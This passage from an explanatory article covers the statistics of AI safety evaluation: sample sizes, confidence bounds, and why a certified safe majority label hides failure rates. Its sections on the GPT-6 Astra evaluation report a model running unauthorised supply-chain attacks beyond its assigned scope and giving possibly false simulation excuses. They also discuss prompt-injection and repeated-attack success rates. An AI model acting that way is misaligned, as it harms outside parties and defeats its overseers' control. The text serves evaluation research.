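The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over almost five billion combinations of settings found no exception under the paper's assumptions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that human raters produced more stable rankings by rating documents once than by rating half as many twice. Dorner and Hardt's advice can fail if the label errors favour the worse classifier, if unlabelled items are expensive or if the goal is to measure accuracy precisely. They also leave open whether it holds for more than two labels, since a plurality vote may extract more information there.

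Other goals require running each prompt more than once. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) studies how often a model's answer differs from its own most probable label, averaged across prompts. With one run per prompt, the observed rate is always zero, because the only answer is also the most common one. A few runs per prompt still give too low a rate, because the most common label among them is partly due to chance.

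For a budget of B runs and two labels, Nowak derives an upper limit on the expected squared error and minimizes it with √(πB/8) prompts and √(8B/π) runs per prompt. For 10,000 runs, this gives about 63 prompts with 160 runs each. But the limit uses the largest possible bias, which occurs when both labels have probability one half on every prompt. If most prompts have a clear winner, the bias is smaller, and using more prompts with fewer runs of each would probably be more accurate.

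In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) ask why a judge changes its verdict. The cause may be the wording of its instructions, the order in which it sees two candidate answers, or chance variation between calls. Separating these causes takes at least two calls for every combination of wording and order. With only a few calls, chance variation makes the verdicts look more sensitive to wording than they are. Measuring how often two separate calls agree removes this bias.

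The correction changed one of their main results. Lowering the temperature of the judge Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced the probability that two calls with the same wording and order would disagree from 35% to under 1%. An uncorrected measure of sensitivity to wording stayed the same, but the corrected one rose almost fivefold. Repeated calls with one wording would therefore have made the judge look much more reliable, even though the choice of wording had come to matter more.

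Feng and colleagues compare two ways to use four calls to reach the judge's final decision. One uses two wordings, each with both orders of the answers, and the other uses four wordings, two in each order. The second plan estimates the judge's average verdict more precisely only if the effect of wording is larger than the interaction between wording and order. Voting isn't always better than a single call. At temperature 0, Qwen's balanced votes often split 2 to 2, and in 905 of 929 such ties the judge had chosen whichever answer came first on all four calls. On 120 new items, when earlier measurements were used to choose between one call and a vote, accuracy averaged 5.9 percentage points higher than with the opposite choice, across five combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule.

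### Certified but incorrect answers

Even with independent samples and no judge errors, a certificate establishes only the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 100 runs is right only about 1% of the time, because extra runs make the vote more likely to pick the most probable answer, which here is the wrong one.

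Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often a majority vote is less accurate than a single answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two small models answered each question about 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest. On each model's worst question, voting reduced accuracy by almost 50 percentage points.

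Even when a model's runs agreed strongly, the answer was often wrong. Qwen gave the same answer in at least three quarters of its runs on 59 questions, and Llama did so on 35. A label with 48 of 64 samples has a p-value of about 0.0001, so the binomial test would certify these answers even after correction for all 198 questions. The most common answer was wrong on 28 of Qwen's 59 questions and 25 of Llama's 35.

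These rates come from two small models answering a deliberately hard test without extended reasoning, and Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but could not evaluate them within the study's budget. The paper cites a 2026 study of financial questions by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten correctly. Of their errors, 60% were on questions where the model gave largely consistent answers across rewordings. Consistent mistakes were much rarer overall than in Bahuguna's data, but checking for agreement would still have missed most of the errors.

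A model's accuracy doesn't determine whether its most common answer is right, because that also depends on how much its wrong answers agree with each other. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with twenty stored answers, eight of them correct and identical. A vote among nine answers drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. With enough runs, an evaluator could certify the most probable answer in both cases, but that answer would be wrong in the first case and right in the second.

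## Does a certified safe label show that a model is safe?

Even when a model's most probable answer is the right one, a certificate leaves out how often the model gives another. An evaluator who wants to base a release decision on certificates needs an argument like this:

1. On every test prompt, the evaluator has certified a safe label, such as "refuse", as the most probable one.
2. A prompt passes if its most probable label is safe.
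3. A model that passes every prompt is safe enough to release.

### Certificates on every prompt

With enough samples, an evaluator can establish the first premise on most prompts, provided they divide the error allowance among the prompts and the judge's errors don't change the most probable label on any of them. Reporting only that every certified prompt came out safe makes the model look safer than it is, because leaving out the undecided prompts tends to remove the requests the model is most likely to answer. Within each of the four models that Larsen tested, prompts that drew more compliance also had less consistent labels, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70.

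The number of certificates doesn't show how safe a model is either. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the models Larsen tested, with only 18.4% of its prompts changing label at least once, but it also had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5% of runs. Qwen3 8B refused in 92.5% of runs, but 27.7% of its prompts changed label. An evaluator could certify Gemma's labels more easily, partly because Gemma was more consistent about not refusing.

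### A prompt that passes and fails four times in ten

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.6 and answers it with probability 0.4. The margin is 0.2, and with two labels the basic Hoeffding formula gives 150 runs. A typical batch of that size has 90 refusals and 60 harmful answers, which the binomial test certifies as "refuse" with a p-value of about 0.02. (Luck makes some batches closer, so a 90% chance of a certificate takes about 270 runs.) The certificate is correct, and the prompt passes. Yet four answers in ten are harmful, and someone who sends the request five times gets at least one harmful answer with probability

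1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92,

if the attempts are independent.

Collecting more data would not make the certified label better evidence of safety. After 15,000 runs, the evaluator would have about 9,000 refusals and 6,000 harmful answers. The evaluator would be almost certain that refusal is the most probable label, but the model would still give harmful answers in about 40% of runs.

With three labels, the failure rate can be even higher. If the model refuses with probability 0.4 and gives each of two kinds of harmful answer with probability 0.3, "refuse" leads by 0.1 and the formula gives 738 runs, but 60% of its outputs are harmful.

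The second premise would make sense if a harmful answer did no more harm than a safe one did good. Let B be the benefit of a safe output and H the harm of a harmful one. Answering is worthwhile on average when the failure rate is below B/(B + H). This threshold is 50% when B and H are equal, but 1% when the harm is 99 times the benefit. When nobody has a good reason to make a request, a safe refusal has very little benefit, so the threshold is even lower.

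Repeated attempts can reverse the pass rule's ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers every harmful prompt 10% of the time, while another always answers a tenth of the prompts and never answers the rest. Both produce harmful output in 10% of runs. Under the pass rule, the first model passes every prompt and the second fails a tenth of them. But after twenty attempts per prompt, the first has given a harmful answer to about 88% of the prompts, and the second to only 10%.

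Real models probably fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, argue that tests with one or a few attempts understate the risk from attackers who can sample many answers in parallel. They describe how the chance of a harmful answer varies between prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1, and use it to predict the success rate of large numbers of attempts. In a simple member of this family with parameters 1 and b, the average chance of a harmful answer in one attempt is 1/(1 + b), and the expected share of prompts that give at least one in n attempts is

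n/(n + b).

With b = 9, the average probability of a harmful answer is again 10%. A harmful answer is the most probable label for only about one prompt in 500, so nearly every prompt could receive a certified safe label. Yet twenty attempts at each prompt would produce at least one harmful answer for 69% of prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of the company's flagship model, uses a much stricter rule for one test. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Under this rule, a 60% refusal rate gives an 8% success rate at five attempts. The card also reports results for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% between one model and the next. "Resisted" is by far the most probable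 label at both rates, so certifying that label would miss the difference between the models, even though failures became about 18 times rarer. If every attempt had the average failure rate and attempts were independent, an attacker making twenty attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time at the old rate and 4% at the new one.

### The GPT-6 Astra evaluation

On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation in which the most probable outcome was safe but the result was still alarming. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) placed OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise had an assigned target, and the model had apparently gained internet access by accident after earlier attempts had failed. The evaluation tested whether the model would go beyond the assignment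 and try to insert malicious code into outside open-source software. Other language models simulated every response, so no real system could be attacked. The institute also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release version of Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but the institute tested it on fewer scenarios.

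"No attack" was therefore the most common outcome for all three models. At a 29.2% attack rate, the margin is 0.708 − 0.292 = 0.416, and the basic formula requires 35 independent runs. The binomial test would need about 60 for a 90% chance of a certificate. The institute's runs were not independent, because it ran each of 100 scenarios five times. But even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, 100 scenarios would be more than enough. The certificate would apply to scenarios like the ones the institute's model-written pipeline produces.

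OpenAI reported a different result in its announcement of Astra. The company ran its own test of whether a model stays within its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The table compares the two tests. The values in the last two columns assume that runs are independent draws at the reported rate.

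| Test and model | Failure rate | Most probable outcome | Runs by the basic formula | At least one failure in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Astra | 29.2% | No attack | 35 | 82% |
| UK AISI, Sol | 6.3% | No attack | 8 | 28% |
| OpenAI, Astra | None observed | Stayed in scope | 6 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Sol | 48% | Stayed in scope | 3,745 | 96% |

A rule based on the most probable outcome passes both models on both tests. Yet Astra failed much more often than Sol in one set of simulations and much less often in the other. These results don't contradict each other, because the two organizations used different scenarios and counted different behaviour as failure. But anyone deciding whether to release Astra would want to know why the results differ, and the pass labels alone wouldn't show that they do.

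The 29.2% figure also understates bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues point out that some runs used up their budget while the model was still at an earlier stage of an attack, and several of those stages already had effects outside the authorized scope. If the only labels are "completed attack" and "no completed attack", these runs are counted as safe.

Different labels would have made Astra look better than Sol in the same simulations. On the ten scenarios that had produced the most trouble in earlier testing, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol never asked. An evaluator who labelled runs only by whether the model asked could easily certify "asks first" for Astra. But the reply was always the same automated message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, and it reached the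 most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs.

### Why winners cannot reveal success rates

Comparisons between models lose information in the same way when the evaluator records only which one won. Xu and colleagues prove this for two actions that an agent might take to recover from a failure, each of which either succeeds or fails. In each round, the evaluator tries both actions once and records only which has more successes so far, or that they are tied. Success rates of p1 and p2 give every possible sequence of these records the same probability as success rates of 1 − p2 and 1 − p1, a result they call *set-path symmetry*.

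For example, rates of 0.9 and 0.8 are indistinguishable from 0.2 and 0.1. Three things can happen in one round:

| Result of the round | Rates 0.9 and 0.8 | Rates 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first action succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Only the second succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74 |

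The lead changes by the same amounts with the same probabilities in both columns. Since rounds are independent, the whole history of leads has the same distribution in both, however long the evaluator continues. The paper's proof turns the first case into the second by replacing each action's outcome with the opposite of the *other* action's outcome, which leaves the difference between the two unchanged in every round.

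With unlimited rounds, the leader frequencies of 0.18 and 0.08 narrow the possibilities to exactly these two pairs of success rates, both with a gap of 0.1. But they don't show whether the better action succeeds 90% or 20% of the time. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is 55%, which is off by 35 percentage points either way. The average success rate of the two actions would identify the correct pair, since it is 0.85 in one case and 0.15 in the other.

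Two safety filters that block harmful requests at rates of 0.9 and 0.8 would likewise produce the same record of winners as two that block at 0.2 and 0.1. An evaluator could certify the better filter in each pair after the same number of tests, even though the better filter in the second pair would let through four in five harmful requests.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the labels of a single prompt. If the only labels are "refuse" and "comply", their probabilities add up to 1, so a margin of 0.2 means the probabilities must be 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator has the counts and can work out the failure rate from them. Readers can't do this if the report gives only the winning label, but the counts are easy to print next to it.

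Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluations of agents report the average success rate, the success rate on further attempts and the share of comparisons in which everything failed, alongside how often repeated tests produce the same winner. In their experiment with recovery actions, choosing the model and action by agreement between tests succeeded in 1.3% of further attempts. Choosing by average outcome succeeded in 6.5%, which is still poor.

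### From the tested prompts to a release

A stricter pass mark for each prompt would still leave the third premise in doubt, because a result on the tested prompts may not hold for slightly different ones. Souly and colleagues repeated their ten most troublesome scenarios with one sentence added to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If we treat the runs as independent, the original wording certifies neither label, since a split of 26 to 24 has a p-value of 0.89, while the clearer wording certifies "no attack" by a wide margin. Users and companies who deploy agents will write their instructions in many ways, and a certificate for one wording doesn't extend to the others. The model also wasn't safe under the clearer wording, since it still attacked in about 8% of runs.

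The tested prompts may also miss whole kinds of failure. Souly and colleagues looked for one type of behaviour in a limited number of scenarios, and write that they are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind.

A release decision is about the whole system, including the safeguards around the model. The institute tested the model with OpenAI's classifiers turned off, and Souly and colleagues expect that the classifiers would have blocked much of what the model did. A model with a poor result may be acceptable behind good safeguards, but that depends on how often the safeguards fail, which the most probable label of the unprotected model does not show.

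### Decisions that are themselves votes

Certifying the most probable label is useful when a system acts on the majority label. Suppose a company runs a model several times on each incoming request, labels each run as "refuse" or "answer", and follows the majority. If the model refuses a particular harmful request with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong 32% of the time with five runs, 15% with 25 runs, and about 2% with 101. A certificate for "refuse" shows that the error rate shrinks towards zero as the company adds runs. If "answer" were the most probable label, adding runs would make the error more likely.

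The company still has to choose a number of votes, and the certificate doesn't show how well that number works. Voting also doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying. Someone who makes five independent attempts gets past the vote of five at least once 85% of the time, and past the vote of 101 about 10% of the time.

Certification is also useful when an evaluator runs a judge several times on one transcript and needs a single verdict that would be unlikely to change if the runs were repeated. A certificate shows which verdict the judge gives most often. That verdict can still be wrong, so the evaluator needs human labels to measure the judge's errors.

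The certificate is also useful to a team deciding which type of failure to fix first. Souly and colleagues found several justifications for attacks in Astra's recorded reasoning, including that the attack would be harmless, that no rule expressly forbade it and that no other route remained. A developer with time to train against only one of these would want to know which is the most common. If 60 failures split 33, 17 and 10 among three causes, the binomial test certifies the first as the most common with a p-value of about 0.03. When two causes are nearly tied, choosing the slightly rarer one does little harm, so the weaker guarantee of a good selection is usually enough. This all assumes that the causes are about equally harmful and equally hard to fix, since a cause half as common but five times as damaging should be fixed first.

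### What a certified unsafe label shows

A certificate for an unsafe label supports a much stronger conclusion than a certificate for a safe one. With two labels, certifying "comply" on a harmful prompt means that the model gives a harmful answer more than half the time under the tested conditions. With three labels, it means more than a third of the time, even if the remaining outputs are all safe. Either rate would fail almost any standard for harmful answers. But a safe certificate is compatible with any failure rate from zero to just under a half, a range that includes most of the rates that matter for release.

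Passing a model also requires a broader claim than failing it. One prompt can be enough to show that a model behaves unacceptably in a situation that matters. An evaluator who passes the model is making a claim about all the situations in which people will use it, most of which nobody has tested. In a change log entry of 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its system card for Astra that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

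Tests of dangerous abilities have the same asymmetry. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK institute expected no model released in 2026 to break into its new simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve of its attempts. Twelve successes out of twelve certify "solved" with a p-value of 0.0005 and show that the model can do it. The institute stressed that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do. A run of failures may mean only that the model needed more time, better tools or a different approach.

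However, an evaluator shouldn't wait for an unsafe certificate before failing a model. Astra, with an attack rate of 29.2%, would never receive one, because "attack" is not its most probable outcome. An evaluator who passes a model because it lacks an unsafe certificate repeats the error in the second premise.

A fail verdict can also be wrong. Souly and colleagues consider the main weakness of their study to be simulation awareness, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. Astra often discussed whether it was in a simulation in its recorded reasoning and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, which may explain part of the increase over Sol. The researchers still consider the behaviour concerning. Within a single run, Astra often described the same target as real at some points and simulated at others, and it sometimes attacked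 targets it had earlier called probably real. Some of the simulation errors it claimed to have found did not exist, so its stated reason for attacking may have been an excuse. The attacks also broke the exercise's instructions, whether or not the model believed the targets were real.

These doubts limit how well the 29.2% figure predicts the rate of attacks in real use. They matter much less for the finding that the model sometimes disregards its authorized scope, and that finding is enough to reject a claim that the model reliably stays within scope.

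## Pass or fail rules based on the failure rate

A safety limit is usually a limit on the failure rate. For example, a model may be allowed to give harmful answers to at most 1% of harmful requests. To show that a model meets the limit, an evaluator needs an *upper confidence bound*. This is a number calculated from the samples that is at least as high as the true failure rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever that rate is. The model passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. A model whose true failure rate is above the limit can pass only if the bound falls below the true rate, which happens with probability at most α.

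*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to control software whose supplier doesn't reveal how it works. The paper distinguishes the confidence level, which describes the uncertainty from a finite sample, from the limit, which describes how much risk the buyer accepts. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires more evidence but doesn't lower the failure rate the buyer allows.

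They also count a run as a failure if the software doesn't complete its task, because software could otherwise avoid every safety violation by ending each run immediately. A language model that refused everything would likewise pass any limit on harmful answers, so an evaluator may want a second limit on refusals of harmless requests.

### When no sample fails

With independent samples and correct labels, a model with failure rate r gives n acceptable outputs in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. For a clean result to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this probability must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

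n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r).

| Limit on the failure rate | Samples needed, all acceptable |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/r. Equivalently, n clean samples give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in the company's own test, but the upper bound this implies depends on the number of runs. Thirty clean runs would give an upper bound of 9.5%, and 3,000 would give 0.1%.

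A plan that allows no failures needs few samples, but a model must be far better than the limit to pass it reliably. With 299 samples and a limit of 1%, a model that fails 0.5% of the time passes only 22% of evaluations. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.035%, roughly 1/28 of the limit.

### When some samples fail

If k of the n samples are failures, the evaluator can use the *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound. It is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly α:

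P(at most k failures in n samples, if the failure rate is p) = α.

The left side is a sum of binomial probabilities. At any higher failure rate, k or fewer failures would be even less probable. When k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = α, so the zero-failure rule is a special case. The next table gives the sample sizes for 95% confidence when the plan allows some failures.

| Failures allowed | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
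|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The evaluator has to choose a row before sampling. Suppose the evaluator instead starts with 59 samples and extends the test to 93, 124 and then 153 whenever the model has too many failures to pass. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass at one of these four checks about 10.6% of the time, roughly twice the intended error rate.

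GS and colleagues prefer the Clopper–Pearson bound to the normal approximation, which is unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. If a test finds no failures, the simplest normal interval has zero width, which implies that the model certainly never fails. The Wilson interval is a better approximation but can still be too lenient. Under its one-sided 95% version, 52 samples without a failure are enough to certify a rate below 5%, but a model with a failure rate of exactly 5% produces such a result 6.9% of the time.

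### Distance to the limit

The number of samples now depends on the distance between the true failure rate and the limit, in the same way that it depended on the margin between two labels. For a true rate p below the limit r, one-sided 95% confidence and a 90% chance of passing, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ (1.645√(r(1 − r)) + 1.28√(p(1 − p)))² / (r − p)².

The table applies it to a limit of 5%. For the last row, where the approximation is poor, it uses the exact zero-failure rule.

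| True failure rate | Distance to the limit | Samples for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | about 15,600 |
| 4% | 1 point | about 3,700 |
| 3% | 2 points | about 830 |
| 2% | 3 points | about 320 |
| 1% | 4 points | about 150 |
| 0.1% | 4.9 points | 59 |

Halving a small distance between the failure rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, as it does for a margin. But the distance and the margin can be very different for the same model. If a model fails 4% of the time and the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the margin is 0.92, and nine runs are enough to certify "safe" as the most probable label about 95% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 5%, a distance of only 0.01, takes about 400 times as many runs.

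Strict limits require many samples even when a model's failure rate is well below them. If the failure rate is half the limit, the test needs about 500 samples for a limit of 5%, about 2,600 for 1% and about 26,000 for 0.1%.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A result can also fall short of a pass without showing that the model is over the limit. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, therefore uses three verdicts based on a confidence interval for the success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

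In Bhardwaj's example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and the observed success rate is 90%. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just over 85%, and the agent passes.

With 200 runs, the verdict depends on the type of interval, so an evaluation plan should name the interval in advance. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 failures in 200 runs has an upper end of 15.02%, just over the 15% limit, so the verdict would be inconclusive. With a one-sided 95% bound, which is enough when the evaluator only wants to limit wrong passes, the upper bound is about 14.2% and the agent passes.

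GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 4 of 49 runs under the clearer instructions. If the runs were independent, the one-sided 95% bounds on its attack rate are 2.8% and 17.7%. A limit of 5% falls between these bounds, so the verdict is inconclusive even though the observed rate is 8%. With a limit of 1%, the model fails because even the lower bound is above the limit.

Under Bhardwaj's rule, a set of test scenarios passes only if every scenario passes. This is cautious, but it makes passing hard. If each of 50 scenarios has a 90% chance of passing and the results are independent, the whole set passes only about 0.5% of the time.

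Bhardwaj also adapts Wald's sequential test to reduce the number of runs. When the required success rate is 90%, the test compares 90% with a clearly worse rate, 80%. Bhardwaj reports that this takes an average of 52 runs if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 100 runs by the normal approximation.

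The saving comes with an indifference zone, because the test limits wrong passes only for agents that succeed at most 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds 85.5% of the time would pass about 56% of the time, even though it falls below the 90% requirement. An evaluator who treats 90% as a strict minimum shouldn't use this version.

### Who bears the burden of an inconclusive result

An inconclusive verdict needs a default outcome, as an abstention does. If the model goes ahead unless the evaluator proves that it fails too often, the developer benefits from a small test. Suppose the limit is 5% and the model's true failure rate is 20%. With ten runs, the evaluator needs at least three failures to prove a violation, so the model gets no fail verdict 68% of the time. With 100 runs, this happens less than 1% of the time.

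If the developer instead has to prove that the model meets the limit, a small test errs towards failing the model, which gives the developer a reason to collect more samples. However, this delays some acceptable models. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 59-sample test with a 5% limit only 55% of the time.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the system's developer or owner has the burden of writing the safety case, and a regulator or accredited third party checks it before approval.

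Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems have no fixed standard of correct behaviour, so developers may argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. If "no worse" only means that a test found no significant difference, a small sample again helps the developer. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts per model would detect a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Bhardwaj's rule for testing whether an agent got worse after an update avoids this problem, because a non-significant result counts as a pass only if the test had enough power to detect a decline.

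Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from the harm each mistake would do. Let L be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model is the better choice only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. If the odds are even before testing and L is 100, a clean result has to reduce them by a factor of at least 100 to justify release.

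Kaur calls a model unsafe if its failure rate is p and acceptable if its rate is p/2. Each clean sample multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). Reducing the odds a hundredfold takes 915 clean samples if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These numbers depend on the rate chosen as acceptable. If that rate were zero, 459 clean samples would be enough for p = 1%. The method also requires stating L and the odds before testing, and people who agree about the data may disagree about both.

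When a wrong release could cause severe harm, L is large, and holding the model back is the better default. For a minor update to an agent that sorts customer requests, delay may be worse than an occasional mistake. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each could cost $25,000 to $75,000 with frontier models, so a team that updates its agent every day can't settle every inconclusive result by running more tests. The team could release a minor update to a few users first if failures are easy to notice and reverse.

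### What a clean result on a red-team suite establishes

Kaur's audit applies these calculations to eight public evaluation suites. A red-team suite is a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. For each suite, Kaur takes the number of prompts, assumes a true failure rate and calculates how often a model with that rate would produce no failures, without running the suite on any model. The table shows five of the suites, and some of its figures come from applying the same formula to their sizes.

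| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound if clean | Chance of a clean result at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

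Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.01% is almost as likely to get a clean result as a perfect model, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

Kaur uses the same calculation to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are worthless. A clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. That is strong evidence about kinds of harm that would otherwise show up in one answer in a hundred. The same result multiplies the odds of 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

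The audit shows what suites of these sizes could establish in ideal conditions. Kaur acknowledges that the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The figures also assume that prompts are independent, so they would be too optimistic if prompts were written from shared templates.

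For rare harms, Kaur recommends better searches for failures instead of ever larger sets of fixed prompts. Suppose a skilled team finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models but in only 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much.

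Those success rates are illustrative. To estimate them, the team has to try its methods on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report the rate for the unsafe ones. Each campaign also counts as a single sample, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt is based on the previous answer and so the prompts aren't independent.

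### When deployment differs from testing

These bounds apply only to the population from which the evaluator drew the prompts. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the user queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attackers' prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those prompts to compare them with.

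*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies what happens when some inputs are rare in testing but common in use. For example, a self-driving car might be tested on data with very little snow and then sold in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of such inputs in the test and δ their share in deployment. An evaluator who draws m test inputs sees none of the rare ones with probability (1 − ε)^m, and then observes no unsafe behavior if the model behaves safely on everything else.

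Suppose risky inputs make up 0.01% of the test population but 20% of real use, and the model always fails on them. A test with 1,000 prompts has no failures 90% of the time. The evaluator then reports an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct for the test population, but the model fails in 20% of real uses.

Better statistics can't solve this problem. Srivastava considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically on all but the risky inputs. For at least one of them, any estimate of the deployment failure rate has an average error of at least

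(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where L here is the difference between the failure rates on risky and other inputs. In the example this is about 4.5 percentage points. Drawing at least one risky input with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 prompts. Choosing each prompt in the light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case that Srivastava constructs, where the risky inputs are scattered at random. Real failures often follow patterns that a skilled tester can look for, so this result doesn't show that such searches are generally useless.

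An evaluator can link the two populations by assuming a limit on how much they differ. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the deployment failure rate is at most c times the test failure rate. With c = 10, the evaluator must show that the test rate is below 0.1% to show that the deployment rate is below 1%, which takes 2,995 samples without a failure instead of 299. In the example above, c is at least 2,000, and the evaluator cannot learn this from the test prompts alone.

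Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest a more detailed method for systems that face several known conditions. The evaluator measures the failure rate in each condition and weights it by how often the condition occurs in use:

total failure rate ≈ sum of (share of use × failure rate in that condition).

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model fails on 1% of those, harmful requests add one failure per 100,000 requests. When the mix of requests changes, the evaluator can recalculate the total without new tests, as long as the failure rate within each condition stays the same. For all the bounds to hold at once, the evaluator must divide the error allowance among the conditions. With three conditions, bounding each failure rate at 1% takes 408 samples without a failure per condition, instead of 299. The method doesn't cover conditions that the evaluator didn't think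 to include.

### Limits in regulation and official guidance

Levy and Perl propose using these ideas to certify AI systems before release. They argue that the main regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, require developers to control risk without specifying an acceptable failure rate. In their scheme, a public authority first sets a limit on the failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is within the limit. Since the authority sets the limit first, a developer can't choose one that the system happens to meet.

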